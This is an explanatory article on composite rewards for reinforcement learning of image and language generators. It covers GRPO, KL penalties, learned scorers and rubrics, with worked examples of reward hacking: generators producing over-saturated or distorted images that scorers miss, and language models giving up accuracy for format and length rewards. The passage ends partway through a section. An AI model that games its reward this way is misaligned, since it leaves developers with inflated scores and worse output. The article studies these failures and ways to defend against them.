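# Composite rewards with vetoes and adversarial review for training generative models

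## How a reward trains a generative model, and what a composite reward contains

A composite reward is a single training score that combines several separate scores. It is used in reinforcement learning for generative models, which produce images, text, music or molecular structures in response to a prompt. Such a model first learns to imitate a large collection of examples. Its developers then often train it further by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more probable. At this stage they give the model no correct answers, only the score, so any errors in the score affect what it learns.

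The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Its designers want some quality, the true reward, but cannot measure it directly at the scale training needs, so they maximise a stand-in, the proxy reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls the difference between the two the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Most mechanisms in composite rewards exist to reduce the reward that hacking earns.

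### One training step

Given a prompt that asks for a shop sign reading BREAD, for example, the policy generates a group of images, which differ because sampling is random. A scorer gives each image a number. The training algorithm compares the numbers within the group and makes a small change to the policy's parameters. Training repeats this over thousands of prompts.

The comparison usually follows Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and judged each output against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's own average. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of output $i$ is

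$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the four signs score 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.36, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.36/4, which is 0.3.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.5 | +1.67 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
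| D | 0.1 | −0.3 | −1.00 |

The update makes A more probable and the other three less probable, pushing against D three times as hard as against B or C. Some software divides the sum of the squared distances by three (the group size minus one), which reduces A's advantage to 1.44. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things the estimate depends on.

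Adding 5 to every reward, or multiplying every reward by ten, does not change the advantages. Rewards of 0.509, 0.503, 0.503 and 0.501 also give the same four advantages as the table, although the gaps are a hundred times smaller and may be only noise in the scorer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward prompts whose outputs vary little. It reports a proposal to drop the division, but also that this would put less weight on hard questions where only a few answers in the group were right, which may be the most useful questions for training. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing from the reward. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

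GRPO needs many outputs per prompt because each output's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others'. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. Groups of 16 are common in work on images and rubrics.

The update itself has a brake. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an output under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The algorithm maximises

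$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

averaged over the group. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, image A brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as probable as when the policy drew it, and pushing D below 0.8 times its old probability brings none either. In text, the ratio applies to each token (a word or piece of a word), and every token in an answer carries the whole answer's advantage. A wrong step in the middle of a good answer therefore gets the same encouragement as the rest.

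### Scores fitted to human choices

Where does a number like 0.9 come from? For qualities such as appeal, the usual source is a model of people's choices. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which users typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. From more than half a million of these records they trained PickScore, a network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score $s$. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability of choice:

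$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

If the first image scores 2 and the second 1, the formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the user's choice. That loss is 0.31 if the user picked the first image and 1.31 if the user picked the second, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. A tie counts as half a choice for each image.

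The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same 73%. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a preference score means little on its own. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so adding a constant to every score in the group doesn't change its result either. *DeepSeekMath* cites this fit with scorers trained on comparisons as an advantage of the method.

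An aesthetic scorer is a similar model trained on different data. The most widely used one, the LAION predictor, is a linear model on top of image features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) report in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that it was trained on 176,000 human ratings of single images on a scale from 1 to 10, and that the highest-rated images were mostly artwork. It estimates how attractive a picture is, regardless of the prompt. When Kirstain and colleagues tested it on their users' choices, it scored 56.8%, the same as random guessing on their measure, which gives partial credit in cases involving ties. PickScore scored 70.5% and human annotators 68.0%. The paper calls PickScore "superhuman", but the annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers who did not know what the user had in mind,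 so the result is weaker than the word suggests. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the prettier image over the one that followed the prompt.

### The penalty for drifting

A scorer is most reliable on outputs like those it saw in training, and a policy that moves far from its starting point may leave that region. The standard remedy is to charge for the distance. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, training maximises

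$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model it started from, and $\beta$ the price. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much more probable the policy makes its own typical outputs than the frozen copy did: it is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a model could answer a prompt in only two ways, with a photograph or a drawing, and began by producing each half the time. After training it produces photographs 90% of the time. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the shift costs about 0.015 of reward. Giving up drawings altogether would cost only 0.028, so on a reward that runs from 0 to 1 a slight taste for photographs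 in the scorer is enough to pay for it.

GRPO adds this penalty to the training objective rather than to the reward, so it does not affect the comparison within the group. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with and without the penalty. On prompts that specify objects, counts and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% either way. An automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it. When PickScore was the reward, quality held up without the penalty, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures.

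Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty lowers performance. Liu and colleagues matched the unpenalised reward by training for longer. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, hold that the penalty limits optimisation and lowers performance. Part of the difficulty is that the KL term penalises any kind of change, so learning to spell incurs the same penalty as learning a scorer's quirk if both move the policy's probabilities equally far. Liu and colleagues also report that some prompts still produced reward hacking with the penalty in place.

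### Diffusion and flow models

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. Black and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to this process by treating each denoising step as a decision and rewarding only the finished image. The probability of a whole image is intractable, but each step in a diffusion model is a draw from a normal distribution, so the algorithm can compute that step's probability. Flow-matching models, a newer family, usually follow a fixed path once the starting noise is set, which leaves nothing to explore. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the usual sampler with a random one that has the same distribution of images at every step. They also cut the denoising from 40 steps to 10 during training, which made training more than four times as fast. The rest of the training loop stays the same. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement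 Learning* (2026) describes a generic version, which samples a group of outputs, scores them, normalises the scores and updates the model. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the same normalised score, called the advantage, is then used for every denoising step of an image. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) doesn't need step probabilities. It adds noise back to finished images and trains the network toward the better ones and away from the worse, and it reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO.

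### The kinds of component

None of these algorithms depends on how the reward is computed. The reward can be one score or a combination of several, and each score is called a component. The most familiar component is the preference reward. For example, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a preference reward to about five million votes from Arena, a site where users compare images from competing models.

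A programmatic check computes its score by a fixed rule. To score lettering in images, Liu and colleagues read the text off the picture and used $r = \max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, where $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits that separate the rendered text from the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text. A sign that reads BRED instead of BREAD is one edit away from a five-letter request, so it scores 0.8. The rule measures only spelling, so an ugly sign with perfect spelling scores 1.

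A rubric score covers what no fixed rule can compute but a reader can still check point by point. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. A second language model, the judge, decided whether each response met each criterion. With $c_j$ equal to 1 for a criterion met and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ its weight, the reward is

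$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights are set by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for a pitfall criterion, which a response meets by avoiding the pitfall. A response that meets two essential criteria and an optional one, but misses an important one and falls into a pitfall, scores 2.3 out of 3.9, or 0.59. A programmatic pass-or-fail check is the special case with a single criterion.

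Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge give one overall score based on the whole list of criteria. This worked better than the weighted sum, which they found easier to interpret but brittle. Compared with a judge that scored from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because HealthBench also grades by rubric and the same judge model, GPT-4o mini, both supplied the training reward and graded the results. Using one generic list of criteria for all prompts worked less well than writing a list for each prompt.

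A detector checks for one known failure. Ban and colleagues saw that some preference rewards encouraged garbled lettering that no prompt had requested, so they had a vision-language model report, yes or no, whether an image contained any. The last kind, the critic, changes during training. Mao and colleagues kept retraining theirs to distinguish the generator's images from a set of high-quality reference images.

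### Four decisions

The components determine which qualities the reward covers, and only the KL penalty protects a quality that none of them measures. The remaining decisions are about aggregation, the rule that combines the components into one number. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, $R = w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_n r_n$.

The sum assumes that the components share a scale, but their raw scores do not. In the Flow-GRPO experiments without a penalty, a full training run on PickScore raised that score from 21.72 to 23.41, while a full run on lettering raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.93. If the raw scores were added, the first improvement would count five times as much as the second, only because their units differ. Ban and colleagues therefore rescale each component before adding them up.

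Weights express how much of one quality a designer would trade for another. Ban and colleagues set all of theirs to 1. But Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), who studied language models trained on several rewards at once in *GDPO*, found that a policy often optimizes whichever reward is easiest to raise, almost regardless of the weights.

Some components can override others. A gate lets a component count only under some condition, such as a bonus for brevity that applies only to correct answers. A veto cancels the reward from another component when a detector flags the output, whereas a weighted penalty may only partly offset it. For example, if garbled lettering raises an image's preference score by 1.5 and a penalty subtracts 1, the lettering still produces a net gain of 0.5.

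## Why a single learned score gets exploited

Reward hacking has so far meant something that happens during training: the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a given proxy makes this possible in the first place. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains a $\pi$ and a $\pi'$ with

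$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Training that moves from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

### When a proxy is safe

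Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it.

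That safety disappears if the robot may act at random, as generative models do. Suppose policy A always cleans only the attic, so it earns 1 on both rewards. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. A scores higher on the proxy, but B scores higher on the true reward.

Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start to decide which of two other policies to follow. The best and worst policies can then be mixed in any proportion, and any other policy equals one of these mixtures on true reward and one of them on proxy reward. If those two mixtures differ, any mixture between them beats the policy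 on one reward and loses to it on the other, which is a reversal. If the proxy has no reversals, the two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the proxy ranks all policies as the true reward does.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help. A finite list of policies does allow safe proxies that differ from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem lacked. A list of two policies shows why it is needed, because any proxy that scores the two differently ranks them either in the same order as the true reward or in the opposite order.

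*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackable standard "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. A reversal may involve two policies that training would never visit, so a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The theorem still rules out any guarantee that rests on the proxy alone. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit the policies or the amount of optimisation, or stop relying on optimising rewards.

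### Qualities the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a common flaw in proxies, the omission of some of the things people care about. In its example, a system that ranks online content affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and space. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the four quantities start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, in that order, and none can fall below zero.

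| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because the system was neglecting revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, every gain comes from reducing diversity and well-being, and the final state is worse than the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which true utility falls below any given level, if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

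The proof depends on the attributes competing for a limited resource. Image qualities may compete less strictly, since nothing obvious prevents a picture from having both vivid colours and correct hands. Where they do compete, adding components to a reward reduces the number of omitted qualities, but the result still applies as long as any are omitted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore favour revising the proxy during optimisation.

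### How far training can push a score

A similar rise and fall occurs when a policy trains against a learned reward. Measuring it with human judges would take a very large number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as a stand-in for the true reward. The gold model compared pairs of answers from a language model, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised the language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

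They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. With constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to each setting, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

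where zero is the score of the starting policy and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak: $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. As an illustration, take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ in the second formula.

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
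| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 |

At a divergence of 148, the policy is no better than when it started. The proxy score keeps climbing, eventually roughly in proportion to $d$, so it can't be used to detect this. Both formulas are empirical fits. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked its prediction up to 60,000. They note that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start.

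Why does the curve turn down? Part of the shortfall is ordinary noise. If the proxy equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed, the expected share of a proxy gain that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var(true)}}{\text{Var(true)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If true quality and the proxy's noise have equal variances, an output that scores two points above average on the proxy is on average one point above average in true quality. This noise slows the gain in true quality but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length stops helping.

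In these experiments, a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score. The Flow-GRPO results on images were more favorable to the penalty, and Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend on training settings. They also point out that reward models correlate with one another. Their gold and proxy models belonged to the same family, so a proxy may stop matching real people's preferences sooner than it stopped matching the gold model.

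Over-optimisation also occurs without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that fit the policy directly to preference data. The reinforcement-learning formula also described these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length in the training objective did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

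### What image generators learn from their scorers

These experiments used text, where a bad answer can be hard to spot, but in images the damage is visible. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the image generator Janus-Pro on different scorers and tracked other quality measures during training.

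Hong and colleagues represented both preference and aesthetic rewards with HPS, which, like PickScore, is a network trained on human choices. They did not train on an aesthetic predictor alone. For prompt consistency, they used Grounding DINO, an object detector that can check whether the requested objects are present, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

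| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object correctness, match with the prompt | Vivid, over-saturated colours; unreliable object placement |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | The reward itself | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Plain scenes built around the object; duplicated or distorted objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, moderately | No clear collapse | More stable, but still over-saturated |

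Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 of about 3,000 steps for the HPS run because the measures collapsed soon afterwards. No run used PickScore as a reward, and it did not improve consistently in any of them.

Under every reward, the generators produced distorted objects and bodies, such as tennis rackets with impossible frames, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that a person had marked as flawed. A scorer earned one point for rating the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. HPS averaged 0.53, hardly better than guessing. The aesthetic predictor averaged 0.42, so it rated the flawed image higher more often than the clean one. ImageReward, the best of the eight existing scorers, averaged 0.68.

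Grounding DINO and ORM failed differently, by giving equal scores to 143 and 149 of the pairs, respectively. Wang and colleagues attribute the ties to compression: a scorer that reduces many qualities to one number has to give the same number to outputs that differ only in ways it doesn't represent. A policy loses no reward by moving from the clean output to the flawed one, and will do so if the flawed output is easier to produce or earns a little more elsewhere.

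Hong and colleagues responded with ArtifactReward, a detector that returns a probability instead of a yes or no. It shows the image to an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and asks whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. If $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers, the reward is

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

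An image with probabilities of 0.2 for yes and 0.6 for no earns 0.75. An automatic procedure rewrote the question using about 200 labelled images, without retraining the vision-language model. In each round, it collected the images that were misjudged under the current wording, generated comments on the errors, drafted new wordings and kept those that best predicted the labels. The final version lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. It scored 0.80 on the image pairs, but the comparison somewhat favours it because it was the only one of the nine scorers that its designers had tuned to make this distinction.

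Adding ArtifactReward to each training reward had the following effect on the 7-billion-parameter generator, whose images GPT-4o graded. T2I-R1 is an existing training recipe that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a visual question-answering model.

| Training reward | Realism alone | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetic grade alone | Aesthetic grade with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
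| None (before training) | 0.55 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

In the HPS row, training raised the aesthetic grade but lowered realism, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its starting level but lost some of the aesthetic gain, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. On the smaller generator, GPT-4o's realism grade rose under every reward even without ArtifactReward, so the hacking is easier to see in the pictures than in these grades. Gains on a second benchmark were small, and not every score improved. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HPS and Grounding DINO, ArtifactReward slightly lowered the perception score,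 from 0.462 to 0.456.

All of these grades come from models. Hong and colleagues did not ask people to compare the trained generators, and a vision-language model used as a grader may share biases with the one inside ArtifactReward. ArtifactReward is also a learned score, and it rated the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. With longer training, a generator could learn to exploit errors of that kind.

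### Averaging scorers, or taking the lowest

If one learned score has exploitable errors, several might cancel them out. The noise formula above shows when this works. Suppose $n$ scorers have errors of variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $c$. The error in their average then has variance

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

Suppose the true reward and each scorer's error both have variance 1. With one scorer, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true reward. Averaging four scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises that share to 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the variance only to 0.85, and the share is 54%. Even an unlimited number of such scorers would raise it no higher than 56%.

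Taking the lowest score is more cautious than averaging. Suppose a clean image gets 0.7 from each of three scorers, and a flawed one gets 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3. The average favours the flawed image, 0.77 to 0.70, but the minimum favours the clean one, 0.7 to 0.3, because only one scorer has to detect the flaw. If the third scorer also fails to detect it and gives 0.8, the minimum favours the flawed image too, 0.8 to 0.7.

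Early work on language models was cautiously positive about ensembles, which are groups of reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) lists them among the methods that can mitigate over-optimisation. It cites *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), whose full title adds that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

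The image study supports the more cautious of those titles. Combining scorers helped the larger generator, which reached a realism score of 0.57 with HPS and Grounding DINO together, against 0.47 with HPS alone. But training still favoured gains in HPS, a problem with summing the scores rather than with either scorer, and no combination of existing scorers meaningfully raised the artefact score. Adding scorers also helps little if they all miss the same thing. In a separate test of faithfulness, also graded by a model, the smaller generator scored 0.764 before training, 0.769 after training on the four scorers of T2I-R1, and 0.902 when ArtifactReward was added as a fifth.

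Hong and colleagues did not train on the lowest of several scores, but four image pairs they published suggest that doing so could still favor flawed images. In all four, HPS rates the flawed image higher, Grounding DINO rates the two equally, and ORM either rates them equally or rates the flawed image higher. For a handbag to the left of a toaster, the clean image scores 0.227 on HPS and 0.60 on ORM, the flawed image scores 0.290 and 1.0, and both score 0.9 on Grounding DINO. No weighting of these three scores can put the clean image ahead, and neither can taking the minimum. The four pairs were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

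Scorers share errors partly because several are built on CLIP. HPS and PickScore are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices, and the LAION aesthetic predictor uses CLIP's features, so all three lose any detail that CLIP discards. Their training data are also similar. If the people who made the choices tended to favour vivid pictures, each scorer fitted to those choices will tend to score such pictures higher. A policy under optimisation also produces images that none of the datasets contained, and the scorers may all be unreliable on them. Even scorers with separate origins can share errors. Grounding DINO was built to detect objects rather than to predict preferences, yet it misses the same flaws, because a racket with a twisted frame is still recognisable as a racket.

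### Whether a better scorer is enough

Gao and colleagues found that improving the scorer helps. In reinforcement learning, $b$ fell smoothly as their proxies grew, while $a$ stayed nearly constant. In the worked example, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the gold score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

More data helps too, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, that a policy's average gain cannot exceed

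$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward across outputs, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons the scorer learned from and $p$ the fraction of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. In the best case, $p = 1$, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to $3.9\sigma$ and a million limit it to $5.4\sigma$. Divergence beyond $\ln(1+2pM)$ cannot raise the limit and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the scorer.

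They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\ln M$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$. The slow growth is therefore more certain than its exact form. The experiment selected or reweighted text answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

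Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, keep the scorer as it is and change how training uses it. They study methods that follow the scorer's gradient, the direction in which the pixels would have to change to raise the score. Such a gradient can lead to changes that people barely notice but that raise the score a great deal, much as small disturbances fool image classifiers. Their method, RSA-FT, replaces an image's score with the lowest score in its neighbourhood:

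$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x+\delta) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

The approximation takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. An image that scores 0.80 with no neighbour below 0.78 now ranks above one that scores 0.90 but has a neighbour at 0.60. RSA-FT also applies a similar worst-case step to the generator's parameters.

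Kim and Sim define sharpness as the gap between an image's score and the lowest score nearby. As Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPS, sharper scores went with lower ratings from scorers not used in training, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. Adding RSA-FT improved AlignProp, one of the gradient methods, the most. On prompts from the HPS benchmark, AlignProp alone raised HPS from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With RSA-FT, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore 21.53.

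Gains on newer generators were smaller. For Stable Diffusion 3 on the same prompts, PickScore was 22.40 before training and 22.41 with RSA-FT under both methods tested, so by that measure RSA-FT undid some damage but added almost nothing. The evaluation also assumes that PickScore and ImageReward have different weaknesses from HPS, which is doubtful because the scorers have so much in common. A comparison by 17 people favoured RSA-FT, but Kim and Sim say it was too small to be conclusive. They leave training algorithms that do not use the scorer's gradient, such as GRPO, to future work.

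Smoothing a score removes narrow peaks, but it would probably leave a bias toward saturated colour, because slightly altered copies of a garish picture are also garish and would score about as high. Smoothing also can't make the score reflect a quality that the scorer never measured, as in the pairs that Grounding DINO scored equally.

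## How adding scores together can fail

If a scorer misses some quality, a designer can add a component that measures it. But adding the new score to the old one creates another problem, even when every component is accurate, because the training algorithm receives only the total, not each component's score.

### Equal totals from different outputs

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems with three rewards between 0 and 1, for a correct final answer, the required format and keeping to a length budget. A correct answer that breaks the format and runs too long scores (1,0,0), and a wrong, overlong answer in the right format scores (0,1,0). With equal weights, both total 1. GRPO gives equal advantages to answers with equal totals, so it encourages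 both equally.

A wrong answer can even outscore a correct one. Suppose a group of eight contains seven wrong answers that are short and well formatted, (0,1,1), and one correct answer that is neither, (1,0,0). The totals are seven 2s and a 1, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the correct one gets −2.65, which means the update pushes hardest against the only correct answer. An answer that earned all three rewards would total 3, but GRPO can reinforce such an answer only if the policy produces one, which becomes less likely as the policy's answers get shorter.

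Yuan and colleagues saw this happen within five training steps. Between steps 35 and 40 of a run with equal weights, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Subtracting accuracy from the sum shows that the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The average length of the answers dropped sharply over the same period.

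The table gives accuracy, format and length scores at the end of training, averaged over three sets of test problems.

| Model | Stage | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Trained on the sum | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | Untrained | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 32.3 |
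| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | Trained on the sum | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 70.5 |

Qwen lost a third of its accuracy. On AIME, the hardest of the three sets, its accuracy fell from 26.0 to 6.8. DeepSeek-Math started with low accuracy and nearly doubled it, so summing scores does not always damage the harder component. The last column rose steeply for both models, so the average alone would not have shown this difference.

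Yuan and colleagues rewarded language models for answering questions correctly and for citing sources that support the answer. Both scores rose on one set of questions, ASQA. On another, ELI5, citation quality rose for both models, but correctness fell from 22.2 to 18.0 for Qwen3-4B and from 21.7 to 14.8 for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why the easier component wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) explains the pattern with a small mathematical model. A policy answers one prompt by choosing among three actions and is scored on two yes-or-no rewards, which can stand for correctness and brevity. One action earns neither reward. The easy action, such as guessing in a few words, always earns the brevity reward and is occasionally correct. The wanted action, working the problem out, usually earns the correctness reward but is rarely brief.

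Compatibility, $\eta$, is the probability that a response earns both rewards, and it is the same for the easy and the wanted action. The primary success rate, $\rho$, is the probability that the wanted action earns the correctness reward when it doesn't earn both. In this example, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, so the wanted action earns the correctness reward most of the time. The averaged reward gives correctness and brevity a weight of 0.5 each, while the true reward is assumed to give correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1.

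| | Easy action | Wanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Brief only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |
| Expected averaged reward | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Expected true reward | 0.19 | 0.829 |

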